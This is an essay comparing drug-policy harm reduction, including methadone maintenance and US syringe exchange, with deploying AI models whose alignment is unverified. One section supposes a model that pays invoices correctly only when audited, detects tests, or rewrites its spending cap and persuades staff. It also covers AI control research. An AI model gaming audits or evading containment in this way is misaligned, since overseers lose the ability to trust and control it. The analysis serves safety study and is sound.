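# Harm reduction as a strategy for deploying AI models whose alignment cannot be verified

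## Harm reduction, abstinence and the problem of unverified AI models

Harm reduction is a policy that lowers the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. The term comes from drug policy, where it includes methadone (a prescribed substitute for heroin), sterile syringes for people who inject, and strips that detect contaminants in street drugs. The opposing rule, the abstinence standard, requires people to stop a risky activity, or not start it, before they get help or permission. A clinic that admits only patients who have already given up heroin applies an abstinence standard. A law would also apply one if it barred companies from using an advanced AI model until they had proved that it has the goals its makers intended.

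No company can supply that proof today. Developers can observe what a model does in tests, but they cannot yet show what it would do in every situation that matters, or why. They can withhold such models until proof exists, or use them under limits and watch them closely. Doctors, officials and drug users have argued over a similar choice for some sixty years and produced a good deal of evidence.

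The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) defines the term as policies that aim primarily to reduce the adverse consequences of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". Some of these measures do reduce consumption, but they aren't judged by whether they do. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) gives the uncontroversial example of Scottish pubs, which introduced glasses that crumble into fine particles when they break, so that nobody can use them as weapons in a fight. This doesn't require anyone to drink less. A harder case comes from Edmonton, where the Alberta liquor board opened a downtown shop early in the day to keep severely dependent drinkers from turning to shoe polish and other potentially lethal substitutes. This would probably increase consumption of ordinary alcohol, so the measure made sense only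 if judged by the number of poisonings rather than the amount people drank.

Supporters of harm reduction disagree about the role of abstinence. The association ranks goals from staying alive, the most immediate, to abstinence, which it considers desirable but difficult. *Barriers to the dissemination of four harm reduction strategies* (Hobden and Cunningham, 2006) found that some authors treat safe, controlled use as the final aim, while others prefer abstinence. Outreach workers may see no conflict between harm reduction and abstinence. *A qualitative exploration of harm reduction in practice* (Owczarzak, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 outreach workers in Baltimore who handed out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Many of them described the work as part of a "path toward recovery". A supporter of harm reduction may well hope that everyone stops using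 drugs, and the dispute is over whether help should wait until they do.

### From the Netherlands and Britain to national policy

Harm reduction is older than its name, and historians choose different starting points for it. Stevens (2022), in *New prospects for harm reduction in the UK?*, starts in 1926, when the British government's Rolleston committee affirmed that doctors could prescribe heroin to people dependent on it. Owczarzak and colleagues begin with the Netherlands in the 1970s, when the government recognised that strict enforcement of the drug laws was itself doing social and political harm. *Open drug scenes*, a comparison of five European cities, traces harm reduction as a systematic policy to Amsterdam, where the city council asked the municipal health service to find ways to reach "unmotivated drug users". The health service sent methadone out in buses and dispensed it from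 police stations. Drug users' own organisations in Amsterdam and Rotterdam had been pressing for such services and had started some of them.

The Dutch kept some conditions. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* (Van den Berg, Smit and colleagues, 2007) describes three kinds of methadone programme, each demanding more of clients than the last. Low-threshold programmes tolerated continued drug use and had no waiting lists. Medium-threshold programmes, provided through family doctors, took clients who had brought their drug use under control, though they also tolerated some use. High-threshold programmes, at addiction clinics, took people who were willing to detoxify. Clients could move from one kind to another.

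HIV turned a local practice into national policy. Tests introduced in 1985 found the virus in about half of the people who injected drugs in Edinburgh. On Merseyside, in north-west England, health workers and probation officers borrowed from gay AIDS activists and the Rotterdam users' union to build what Stevens calls the "Mersey Model". In 1988 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the British government's expert committee, concluded that limiting the spread of HIV mattered more than insisting that people stop using heroin. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1988), the government accepted that services should help people lower their risks, but only "as an intermediate goal in getting them to stop drug misuse altogether".

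Australia adopted "harm minimisation" as national policy in 1985, and Canada made harm reduction the framework of its drug strategy in 1987. By 1990, 14 European countries had syringe programmes. Harm Reduction International's *Global State of Harm Reduction* (2025) counts 112 countries whose national policies explicitly support harm reduction, four more than in its previous count.

Official support for harm reduction has not always lasted or come with funding. Scotland in 2008 and England in 2010 published drug strategies that put "recovery" first. According to Stevens, the backlash in Britain focused on how few patients in substitution treatment stopped using controlled drugs altogether, while by a later estimate the same treatment was preventing about 880 fatal overdoses a year by 2008. Both figures could be correct, because critics were counting people who stopped using drugs and defenders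 were counting deaths prevented.

The same dispute is under way in the United States. In its July 2025 executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, the Trump administration instructed the health department not to fund "harm reduction" efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use" (quoted in Roll Call, *Harm reduction techniques being phased out under Trump*, 2025). In April 2026 a federal agency told the organisations it funds that they could no longer buy drug test strips with its money. Opponents of the strips argue that they enable drug use and distract from recovery (Sisk, *‘A Hard Time’ as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses*, 2026). Supporters reply that people who know what is in a drug are less likely to die of it.

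### Three separate claims

Arguments for harm reduction usually run together three claims, each of which needs its own support.

One claim is a prediction that the activity will continue whatever the authorities do. The International Harm Reduction Association bases its case on this, observing that many people go on using drugs "despite even the strongest efforts" to prevent it. Another is the causal claim that harm can fall while the activity continues. A third is that help should not depend on stopping. This is partly a moral claim, and the association holds that people who use drugs do not forfeit their human rights, including the right to health care. It is also partly factual. Hobden and Cunningham report the psychotherapist Patt Denning's argument that programmes that require abstinence for entry are themselves harmful because they exclude people they could have helped.

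Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Glass that crumbles when it breaks would prevent injuries even in a town where the police could easily stop pub fights, so it can be possible to reduce the harm from an activity that could also be ended. People may keep using a drug so toxic that no precaution makes much difference, as the prediction says, but then the remedy is useless. A doctor may think it wrong to refuse treatment even while believing that refusal would frighten some patients into giving up heroin. An official can accept both the prediction and the remedy but still set conditions for some services, as the Dutch did in their high-threshold programmes.

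The case for deploying unverified AI models has the same three parts. The prediction is that companies somewhere will keep building and using advanced models even if one developer or country abstains. The causal claim is that limits and monitoring can prevent serious damage from a model with bad goals. The claim about conditions is that permission to use a model should not depend on proof that its goals are good. A company that defends its plans by pointing to its competitors gives evidence for the prediction at most, since what competitors do doesn't show whether the company's own safeguards work.

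### Why good behaviour in tests does not prove good goals

Alignment is the degree to which an AI model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Researchers can inspect a model's behaviour but, for the most part, not its goals, because developers train the model rather than writing goals into it line by line. In training, they repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Researchers can read some of what those numbers represent, but not enough to list the model's goals with confidence.

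Suppose a company trains a model to pay its suppliers' invoices, and an auditor marks each payment during training as right or wrong. The model could earn full marks by aiming to pay what the company owes or by aiming to win the auditor's approval, because both goals lead to the same payments while the auditor checks every payment. After deployment, the auditor checks one invoice in fifty. On the other forty-nine, a model that aims for approval has no reason to pay the right amount, and it may have a reason not to if a wrong payment makes the next audit easier to pass.

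More tests of the same kind do not help much. If the engineers start out thinking the two goals equally likely, and either would produce a perfect score, then a perfect score leaves the goals equally likely. It is still evidence of a low error rate. After 3,000 independent test invoices without an error, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. But that figure applies to invoices like the ones in the test, processed while an auditor is watching.

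The company might make its audits unpredictable, so that the model could not tell which payments someone would check. This would make the payments more accurate but would not reveal the model's goal, since a model that seeks approval would then have every reason to pay correctly. It also works only while the model cannot tell which payments are checked. If the test invoices all come from suppliers that do not exist, a capable model may notice. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it makes behaviour in tests a weaker guide to behaviour in use. Evaluators have already measured it in leading models.

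Verifying a model's alignment would require evidence strong enough to rely on even where the model could cause severe harm unobserved. Passing tests can contribute to this evidence but is not enough on its own. A model without this evidence may still be well aligned, just as an untested street drug may contain no fentanyl.

Containment aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, by limiting what it can reach or do, monitoring it, and keeping the power to stop it. The invoice company could cap each payment at £500, allow forty payments a day, and require a human signature before money goes to a new bank account. It could then lose at most £20,000 a day. The company can guarantee this without knowing anything about the model's goals, provided the cap holds. But a model that can write software may be able to alter the program that enforces the cap, or to persuade a tired employee to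 sign. Containment therefore requires the company to judge whether the barriers are strong enough for the model's abilities, and the answer can change with each new model.

AI control is the research programme that addresses this second question. It aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned and work against their overseers. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a model to attempt sabotage and count how often the safeguards catch it. The results can go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case may rest on evidence of alignment, on containment, or on both. The stated use matters because a spending cap that makes a model safe for paying invoices would not make a model safe for running a laboratory.

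### Between no training and general release

Talk of deploying or not deploying a model suggests a single switch. In practice a developer has at least five options.

| Option | What the developer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Leaves the model unbuilt | Others build similar models; users lose the benefits |
| Training without use | Builds and tests the model, then stores it | Thieves copy it; it causes harm during training or tests |
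| Internal use only | Lets employees use it for the company's own work | It damages the company's systems or its later models, out of public view |
| Restricted release | Gives selected customers access on agreed terms | A customer misuses it, or it fails in a setting the developer did not foresee |
| General release with monitoring | Opens it to the public, watches its use and can withdraw it | A fault reaches many people before anyone notices |

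The abstinence standard for AI usually forbids deployment without proof of alignment. Until that proof exists, it permits only the first two options. A stricter version also forbids training, on the ground that a sufficiently capable model could do harm before anyone decided to use it. Harm reduction covers the last three options, provided that the limits lower the expected damage. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, falls outside this range of options because the developer can neither monitor every copy nor recall them.

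The table's order does not reliably show which deployments are more dangerous. Internal use exposes fewer people than a public release, but employees may give a model access to the company's source code and to the systems that train its successors, which no customer would get. A restricted release to fifty hospitals could be safer than internal use or much more dangerous, depending on what each model can access.

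### What evidence, and from whom

The oldest objection to harm reduction is that it encourages people to take more risks. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone or something else bears or softens the consequences. Risk compensation is a change towards riskier behaviour that offsets part, all or more than all of a safety improvement. If a measure cuts the harm from each occasion of drug use by 30 per cent, total harm still falls unless the number of occasions rises by more than about 43 per cent. An objector therefore has to show that use rose enough to outweigh the benefit, not just that it rose. The same calculation applies to a developer that deploys AI models more freely because it trusts its containment, but nobody yet knows the percentages.

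Harm is hard to measure, so officials often use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the outcome that matters. Alcohol consumption is a natural proxy for alcohol problems, but a misleading one. In Canadian survey data from 1993, which Single reproduces, 17 per cent of light drinkers who had five or more drinks at a sitting at least seven times a year reported problems from drinking. Among people who drank much more each week but never that much at once, the figure was 7 per cent. A policy aimed only at weekly totals would have missed many of the people in trouble. Test scores for AI models have roughly the same weakness as weekly drinking totals. They are easy to collect and related to the outcome, but they can lead to the wrong conclusion.

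Some evidence comes only from failure. A warning shot is a visible but survivable accident that prompts stronger precautions. Relying on warning shots means assuming that the early accidents will be both noticeable and small. Other evidence can be gathered only by trying a policy. For example, syringe exchange schemes had to be running before anyone could tell how well they worked, and delaying them risked more infections. In 1988 the British advisory council asked for more of these schemes. According to Hansard, the minister replied that an evaluation of 15 pilot schemes looked promising in some respects but did not yet justify an expansion in England. He also acknowledged that some local agencies had already set up their own schemes, and he promised them guidance.

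A regulator ruling on containment for an advanced AI model would face the same difficulty, and would also often have to rely on evidence from the company that wants to deploy the model, which usually runs most of the tests and keeps most of the records. The pilot schemes, by contrast, had an evaluation that the government could weigh for itself. This leaves open what evidence should decide how much imperfection to accept, and who should produce it.

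## Methadone maintenance: treatment that does not require abstinence

In methadone maintenance, a clinic gives someone dependent on heroin a daily dose of another opioid, often for years. The patient doesn't have to give up heroin first. Several American clinics had tried something similar after 1914, legally supplying heroin or morphine to people who kept relapsing. By 1923 all of them had closed because, according to Kleber's *Methadone Maintenance 4 Decades Later*, officials judged them failures for not producing abstinence. Federal agencies also prosecuted doctors who prescribed for people with addictions, indicting about 25,000 between 1919 and 1935. The Supreme Court ruled twice that the law did not forbid such prescribing, but most doctors avoided it for forty years. The usual treatment in that period was withdrawal, and most patients relapsed soon afterward.

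### How the drug works

Heroin wears off within hours, so a dependent person typically needs it three or four times a day. Methadone acts on the same receptors in the brain, but the body breaks it down slowly. One dose by mouth prevents withdrawal for 24 to 36 hours, so a patient can visit a clinic once a day and spend the rest of the day at work. The clinics of the 1920s couldn't offer this schedule because they dispensed short-acting drugs.

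Methadone also blunts the effect of heroin through tolerance, the body's adaptation to a drug, which makes the same amount do less. Because opioids can substitute for one another, a steady dose of methadone keeps a patient tolerant of heroin too, so an ordinary street dose produces little pleasure. The doctors who developed the treatment tested this in a double-blind experiment, injecting methadone patients with heroin, other narcotics or salt water without patients or staff knowing which. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, the patients felt much less euphoria from the narcotics than they otherwise would have. A large enough dose of heroin may still produce euphoria, which is one reason Kleber gives for preferring daily methadone doses of 60 to 120 milligrams or more now that street heroin is purer.

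The body breaks methadone down slowly, which makes the first weeks of treatment dangerous. If the body clears half of the drug every 24 hours, a patient who takes 30 milligrams a day has 45 in the body after the second dose, 52.5 after the third, and eventually about 60. If it takes 36 hours to clear half, the total climbs to about 81. A daily dose that seems mild at first can therefore stop a patient's breathing within days.

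### What counted as recovery

Vincent Dole, a specialist in internal medicine, and Marie Nyswander, a psychiatrist who had spent years watching patients relapse after psychotherapy, developed the treatment. *A medical treatment for diacetylmorphine (heroin) addiction* (Dole and Nyswander, 1965) described 22 men who had been addicted for a median of nine and a half years. On methadone, their craving eased, and they found jobs, returned to school and reconciled with their families. The study had no comparison group, and half the men had been observed for three months or less.

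*Heroin Addiction* (Dole and Nyswander, 1967) reported that, two years later, the programme had admitted 304 patients, of whom 91 per cent were still in treatment. About 70 per cent of those who had been in treatment for at least six months were working or studying. However, the programme had turned away 35 per cent of applicants, including people with psychosis or a disabling addiction to alcohol, and it kept everyone it accepted in hospital for six weeks while doctors slowly raised the dose. An ordinary clinic that accepted everyone could expect worse results.

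Their definition of success departed further from existing practice than the drug did. They judged treatment by "the ability of the patients to live as normal citizens in the community", whereas other programmes sought total abstinence, even if that meant keeping people in an institution. By the abstinence standard, all of the roughly 276 patients still taking methadone were failures, however well they were living.

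Theft and other antisocial behaviour largely disappeared once methadone relieved the craving. This suggested to Dole and Nyswander that addiction had caused the behaviour, whereas most doctors thought that people became addicted because they were weak or antisocial. Dole and Nyswander proposed that addiction was a metabolic disease. The treatment could work even if this theory was wrong, and they admitted that nobody knew why some people who try heroin continue and others stop.

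### The trials

In the first controlled study, Dole and colleagues offered methadone to some heroin-dependent prisoners in New York but not others. According to Rankin and Mattick's *Review of the Effectiveness of Methadone Maintenance Treatment* (1997), all the untreated men became readdicted soon after release. None of the treated men went back to regular daily use.

The best-known trial took place in Hong Kong, where a government working party had concluded unanimously in 1965 that methadone could not work "when the patient was at liberty". The trial began in 1972, and Newman and Whitehill published the results in 1979. Newman (2017) describes the design in *Globally Informed, Locally Responsive*. Doctors put 100 long-term heroin users on 60 milligrams of methadone a day in hospital, then randomly assigned them to two groups of 50. One group stayed on methadone, at an average of 97 milligrams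 a day. The other received one milligram less each day until they were taking only a placebo. Neither patients nor staff were told who was in which group.

Nobody in either group left during the first weeks after discharge. At a later count, 38 of the methadone patients were still attending, against 5 of the others. After three years, 28 of the methadone patients (56 per cent) and 1 of the others (2 per cent) were still attending.

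Retention is a proxy measure, and in this trial it was biased towards methadone. Placebo patients had little reason to keep visiting the clinic once their methadone had run out, and had probably guessed from the withdrawal symptoms that they were taking a placebo. Criminal convictions are better evidence because they don't depend on attendance. Over the three years, the placebo group averaged 3.17 convictions per patient and the methadone group 1.41.

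Newman had helped build Hong Kong's methadone programme and was not neutral, but other researchers found similar results. EMCDDA's *Methadone substitution treatment vs opioid withdrawal to retain patients in treatment*, the EU drugs agency's summary of a 2009 World Health Organization review, covers three randomised trials with 505 participants. Patients on methadone were about three times as likely to stay in treatment as those withdrawn from opioids and given a placebo, and about a third as likely to use illicit opioids. Researchers in San Francisco compared maintenance with a stronger alternative than a placebo, a 180-day methadone withdrawal programme with extra psychological and social support. UCSF (2000) reported that the maintenance patients still used less heroin and took fewer risks such as sharing needles.

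Hong Kong's government opened a pilot clinic in 1972 and three more two years later, and then committed itself to treating everyone who asked, all before the results of its own trial were published. Newman, then a consultant to the government, had advised it to hold back on maintenance until it had enough trained staff, but he later wrote that it had been right to ignore him.

### Why leaving treatment is dangerous

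Trials of a few hundred people are too small to measure deaths reliably, so researchers follow large groups of patients as they enter and leave treatment. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of 122,885 people treated with methadone. The death rate was 11.3 per 1,000 person-years in treatment and 36.1 out of it, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. For fatal overdoses, the rates were 2.6 and 12.7.

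Five of the more recent studies show when the deaths occurred:

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| First four weeks on methadone | 11.4 |
| Remaining time on methadone | 5.8 |
| First four weeks after leaving | 32.1 |
| Remaining time after leaving | 13.5 |

The high death rate at the start of treatment is consistent with methadone building up in the body. The much higher rate after leaving probably reflects lost tolerance. Once patients stop taking methadone, they gradually lose their tolerance for large opioid doses, so returning to their old dose of heroin may be fatal. Sordo and colleagues point to similar peaks in drug deaths after people leave prison or hospital.

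These comparisons are observational. Patients may leave because their lives are already in crisis, and some would have been at higher risk of death even if they had stayed. When researchers adjusted for differences such as age and severity of drug use, the gap stayed the same or widened, but they had measured most of those differences only at the start. The gap also varies from place to place. In New South Wales between 2012 and 2018, *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* found 8.4 deaths per 1,000 person-years during treatment with methadone or similar drugs and 12.1 afterwards, a substantial difference but much less than threefold.

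The pattern makes an abstinence standard hard to enforce safely in a methadone programme. A clinic that expels a patient for using heroin sends someone it knows is using into the most dangerous month. Kleber calls the right response to such patients "contentious", since keeping a disruptive patient can harm the others.

### One dependence for another

The main objection to methadone has always been that it replaces one addiction with another. Kleber recounts that the director of a drug-free residential programme said giving methadone to addicts was like giving money to bank robbers. Others feared that a cheap medicine would let politicians forget the poverty in which heroin spread.

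The objection is right about the pharmacology. Patients on methadone are physically dependent on it and get sick if they stop abruptly. Many need it for years and some for life, and it doesn't stop them from using cocaine or sedatives. Dole replied that "addiction is a medical disease" (Chestnut Health Systems, 2015), and supporters often compare methadone to insulin for diabetes. That comparison depends on claims about the causes of addiction that Dole and Nyswander had not proved. A stronger reply is that if heroin dependence is bad because of overdose, infection, theft and days spent looking for the next dose, then methadone reduces most of that harm while leaving the dependence in place. This will not satisfy someone who thinks dependence is bad in itself, but they would need to explain why avoiding it is worth the extra deaths.

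Patients often share the critics' goal. In a Hong Kong survey almost 25 years after the programme began, 55 per cent of patients said they had come to get off drugs altogether. Another survey, in 1996, found that half of current patients had been in treatment for at least 15 years. The clinics had long since stopped distinguishing "maintenance" from "detoxification" and called both methadone treatment.

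### Supervised doses and take-home doses

A maintenance dose can kill someone who has no tolerance, such as a patient's child, so American rules tightly controlled the drug. Only certified clinics could dispense it for addiction, and before 2020 most patients had to come in five or six days a week and take each dose in front of staff. Clinics also tested patients' urine for other drugs. Patients could earn take-home doses by staying off illicit drugs and holding a job, up to a month's supply after two years.

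These controls had drawbacks. Daily attendance is hard for anyone with a job, small children or a long drive to the clinic. In a 1995 review, which Kleber quotes, the US Institute of Medicine concluded that policy put "too much emphasis on protecting society from methadone" and too little on protecting it from addiction. Hong Kong made its urine tests voluntary from the start and still kept patients in treatment for decades.

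The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) is the federal agency that oversees methadone clinics. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, it allowed clinics to give up to 28 days of doses to stable patients and 14 days to less stable ones, if their state agreed. Nora Volkow, who heads the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that she had worried patients would inject or sell the extra methadone.

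Deaths involving methadone did jump that spring. In *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths*, Harris, Long and colleagues (2023) estimated 115 more deaths in April 2020 than expected from the earlier trend, followed by a steady decline. They describe a disagreement over what the jump meant. Kleinman and Sanches found 39 per cent more deaths in the year after the change than in the year before, and warned against making the new rules permanent. Jones and colleagues, including Volkow, noted that other overdose deaths had jumped too and that the monthly trend in methadone deaths had not worsened afterwards. According to Treatment Magazine's *More Evidence Is In*, methadone's share of all overdose deaths fell from 4.5 per cent in January 2019 to 3.2 per cent in August 2021. This decline is weak evidence, because a surge in fentanyl deaths would shrink methadone's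 share even if methadone deaths were rising.

Comparing states helps to separate the effect of the take-home rule from that of the pandemic. Harris (2024), in *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality*, found that methadone deaths rose by about 51 per cent in April 2020 both in states that allowed extra take-home doses and in states that did not. This suggests that something other than the extra doses caused the jump. But the second group was only Hawaii, Montana and Wisconsin, where deaths rose from about five a month to about eight. Harris also estimated in one calculation that the policy added 53 deaths a month, but attributes this result mainly to the pandemic. The method also compared numbers of deaths rather than rates, so the same percentage rise would look far bigger in 42 jurisdictions than in three small states.

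*U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) examined Ohio, Indiana and Florida, which adopted the looser rules and then dropped them. Dropping them made no detectable difference to methadone deaths, compared with 16 states that kept them. The adjusted estimate was compatible with anything from 0.13 fewer deaths per 100,000 people each quarter to 0.11 more. Since the national rate was about 0.24, the study could have missed a change of nearly half that rate. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* found a troubling rise in deaths in rural counties around small towns after the change, although deaths fell in the centres of large cities.

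This evidence suggests that take-home doses are unlikely to have caused a large national increase in methadone deaths, but a small one is possible. Death certificates don't record whether the methadone came from a clinic, a pain prescription or a dealer, so better death statistics alone won't show whether take-home doses were responsible. Take-home doses also had benefits. In a study cited by SAMHSA, patients who received more of them were more likely to stay in treatment and less likely to use illicit opioids.

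The agency made the looser rules permanent in 2024 and required clinics to comply by 2 October. The new rule drops the labels "stable" and "less stable" and ties the maximum take-home supply to time in treatment. According to the law firm Reed Smith, patients can take home up to seven days of doses in their first two weeks. States and clinics may remain stricter, and several states have withdrawn the extra doses.

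### Trust granted in steps

When a patient swallows a dose of methadone in front of a nurse, the clinic hardly has to trust the patient, because nothing is left to sell or to leave within a child's reach. This may be part of why Hong Kong could manage without compulsory urine tests. Each take-home dose gives up some of that protection. Under the older American rules, clinics increased the number of take-home doses gradually, so a patient who had misled the staff early on could misuse a few doses rather than a month's supply, and the clinic could go back to daily visits if something went wrong.

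A gradual approach depends on good evidence for each step. Patients have an obvious reason to say they have stopped using heroin, so a clinic needs more than their word. Most patients surveyed at a Sydney clinic reported using less heroin, and Rankin and Mattick checked this claim against 1,479 random urine samples from the previous year. They found no sign of heroin in 94 per cent of the samples.

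Random timing matters because a patient who knows the date can stay off heroin for a few days beforehand. The Sydney clinic tested each patient about six times a year. If heroin shows up in urine for three days, someone who uses it once a week has about a 3 per cent chance of passing all six tests, while someone who uses it once a month has about an even chance. The tests therefore catch regular use more reliably than occasional lapses. They also don't show what happened to take-home doses.

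Even so, a patient who has taken heroin cannot choose to produce clean urine, and staff can prevent a swap by watching the patient give the sample. A developer that widened an AI model's permissions as gradually would need a test that is as hard to fake, but evaluation awareness makes such a test difficult to design.

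## Syringe exchange in the United States: how a demand for proof delayed the proof

In 1981, doctors first saw AIDS in people who injected drugs. Scientists had no test for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, until 1984 or 1985. By then, about half of the people who injected drugs in New York City had HIV, which spread among them through shared syringes. At a syringe exchange, people trade used syringes for sterile ones, whether or not they intend to stop using drugs.

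Amsterdam already had a syringe exchange. According to Des Jarlais (2017) in *Harm reduction in the USA*, the city started it to prevent hepatitis B after a large pharmacy stopped selling syringes to drug users, and expanded it rapidly once tests found HIV in more than 30 per cent of local injectors. British health officials travelled to New York to learn about the epidemic there, then set up pilot exchanges in Britain. After evaluating the pilots, Britain built a national programme.

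New York moved more slowly. Its health department proposed a pilot in a 1985 memo, but someone leaked the memo to the police, who in effect vetoed the pilot. A small trial opened at a single site on 7 November 1988. The city was in the middle of a violent crack cocaine epidemic, and many Black New Yorkers strongly opposed giving out syringes; one opponent called the trial "genocide".

The trial enrolled 250 people in its first ten months, and three-quarters of them eventually accepted a referral to drug treatment. In February 1990 the new mayor, David Dinkins, ordered the health department to end it. His spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*N.Y. to Stop Supplying Clean Needles to Drug Addicts*, 1990) that the trial condoned drug use and "did not show any scientific results" because so few people had taken part.

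A trial of that size could not have shown an effect on HIV. *Preventing HIV Transmission* (1995), a review by a National Research Council panel, cites later research which found that frequent injectors in New York who did not use exchanges were catching the virus at a rate of 4 to 7 per 100 people a year. If half of the 250 clients were still uninfected, and the rate was 5 per 100, about six of them would have caught HIV in a year without an exchange. An exchange that cut the risk by a third would have reduced this to about four, and a difference of two infections could easily be chance. The mayor's office was right about the lack of results, but the remedy was a larger trial, which the city's previous health commissioner had recommended.

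### The federal ban

Three days before the New York trial opened, Congress passed a law on AIDS research and education. A clause still in the U.S. Code bars the use of the law's funds to give people syringes for illegal drugs unless the Surgeon General finds that a demonstration exchange would reduce both drug abuse and the public's risk of HIV.

Under the actual wording of the condition, an exchange had to reduce drug abuse, although its purpose was to prevent infections among people who went on using drugs. The Surgeon General also had to determine that a demonstration would work before the government could pay for the syringes to run one. These terms differ from Des Jarlais's summary of the condition as proof that exchanges were "safe and effective", which is the standard for new medicines.

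Congress wrote several more bans over the next few years, and their conditions varied a good deal. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists them in *Needle Exchange Programs* (1993).

| Law | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|
| Drug-treatment grants to states, 1988 | Nothing; the ban also covered bleach for cleaning needles |
| AIDS research and education, 1988 | A finding that a demonstration exchange would reduce drug abuse and HIV risk |
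| AIDS care grants, 1990 | Nothing |
| Health spending acts, 1990 and 1991 | The President's certification that exchanges stop HIV spreading and do not encourage drug use |
| Health spending act, 1993 | The same finding, but from the Surgeon General; authorised demonstrations and studies were exempt |

Drug regulators can require proof before a new medicine is used because they let its maker run trials first, and the maker has a commercial reason to pay for them. No company stood to make much money from proving that syringe exchanges worked, and in the late 1980s the federal government, the main funder of HIV prevention research, would not pay for studies of them. Des Jarlais calls this a catch-22, because federal money could not support exchanges without research, but without federal money there were few exchanges to study and little money to study them. Any rule that requires proof before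 use, including one for AI models, has to leave someone able to gather the proof.

Accounts differ on whether the law prevented the research. Des Jarlais, Pinkerton and colleagues (2013), in *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV*, write that federal policy prohibited it. GAO concluded that the law allowed the health department to fund studies and even demonstrations that gave out needles, but that the department had not run any such demonstrations. So at least part of the obstacle was the government's choice, which it began to reverse in 1992 with grants for research on exchanges in New Haven, San Francisco and Seattle. Heimer, Kaplan and colleagues (1993), in *Needle exchange decreases the prevalence of HIV-1 proviral DNA in returned syringes*, describe the New Haven work as the first federally funded evaluation of an American exchange.

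Before that, private foundations paid for the research. The American Foundation for AIDS Research funded studies in Tacoma, Washington, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation funded the early work in New Haven, Connecticut. Evidence from abroad could not fully replace American studies. Eight of the nine research projects GAO reviewed were foreign, but the National Research Council's panel later left foreign programmes out of its most detailed analysis because other countries' laws and cultures were too different.

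### Tacoma: comparing users with non-users

Tacoma's exchange began in August 1988, when a community group told city officials its plan and set up a folding table on a downtown pavement. The local health department took over the funding five months later, and a judge ruled the exchange legal in 1990.

HIV was rare among people who injected drugs in Tacoma, so researchers would have had to wait years to count enough new infections. They used hepatitis B and C as proxies, since both spread through shared syringes and were more common. Holly Hagan and colleagues compared 28 injectors who had recently fallen ill with hepatitis B to 38 who had never had the virus. Of the 28 who fell ill, 21 had never used the exchange, compared with about 10 of the 38 others. The odds of never having used the exchange were 8.4 times as high among those who fell ill.

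Some of that difference came from age, sex, race and years of injecting. After the researchers adjusted for these, the ratio was 5.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 20.4. The interval is wide because the study was small, but even its lower end favours the exchange. A similar comparison for hepatitis C gave an adjusted ratio of 7.3.

Interviews suggest that the exchange's clients were not especially careful people who would have stayed healthy without it. They reported injecting with borrowed or rented syringes 56 times in the month before they joined and 30 times a month afterwards, while their total injections hardly changed (155 and 152). They were also more likely than non-clients to be living on the street or in shelters. Clients may have shaped their answers to please interviewers, but that would not explain the difference in hepatitis, which researchers measured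 from blood samples.

Hepatitis B also fell across the county. Doctors reported 39 new cases among injectors in the second half of 1989 and 9 in the second half of 1990, while cases from sexual contact stayed roughly level. The National Research Council's panel thought the sharp drop after the exchange opened was consistent with it having an effect. But in these figures, most of the drop came more than a year after the opening, so it fits the exchange's later growth better than its start.

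### New Haven: testing the syringes

New Haven's exchange opened in November 1990 and operated from a van. HIV was common among the city's drug injectors, but repeatedly testing clients for it raised privacy and confidentiality problems. The Yale researcher Edward Kaplan and his colleagues decided to test the syringes instead.

A new syringe contains no HIV. It can acquire the virus only when an infected person uses it, and the longer it stays in use, the more people are likely to inject with it. A syringe exchange takes used syringes away sooner, so it can reduce the proportion of syringes that carry HIV even if people share as often as before.

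Staff numbered every syringe and gave every client a code name, so they could record how long each syringe was out and whether the same person returned it. The average time in circulation fell from about seven days in December 1990 to about three days the following September. Laboratory staff also tested a sample of returned syringes for traces of HIV. Of the street syringes collected before the programme, 67.5 per cent had tested positive. Among returned syringes, the figure was 63.9 per cent in the exchange's first month and 40.6 per cent within three months, but it later rose to 48.5 per cent at the end of 1991.

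The remaining step was to get from syringes to people. Des Jarlais, Pinkerton and colleagues give a simple formula from a later model based on Kaplan's:

new infections per person = (1 − *p*) × *l* × *c* × *a*

Here *p* is the proportion of injectors who already have HIV, *l* is the average number of times a person injects with a borrowed syringe in a given period, *c* is the proportion of borrowed syringes that carry the virus, and *a* is the chance that one injection with such a syringe infects someone. If *c* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the other three values stay the same, new infections fall by a third, whatever those values are. This is useful because *l* and *a* are hard to measure. Kaplan's own model used two linked equations to follow infection in people and syringes over time, and he estimated from it that the exchange cut new infections among its clients by 33 per cent over a year.

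GAO hired two outside experts to examine the model. They thought that 33 per cent was probably too low, because Kaplan had assumed that clients did not change their behaviour at all. He had also assumed a sharing rate of 31.6 per cent, the proportion of syringes returned by someone other than the original recipient. Using the 8.4 per cent that clients reported would have made the exchange look more effective.

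A change in clientele could also have lowered the proportion of syringes with HIV, which fell from 67.5 to 43 per cent over seven months. White clients, who were at lower risk of HIV, rose from 17 to 38 per cent of participants in the same period. The team calculated what infection rates in each group's syringes would produce both figures if the exchange itself had no effect. The rate would have to be 87.3 per cent for non-white clients and minus 29.2 per cent for white clients, and a negative rate is impossible.

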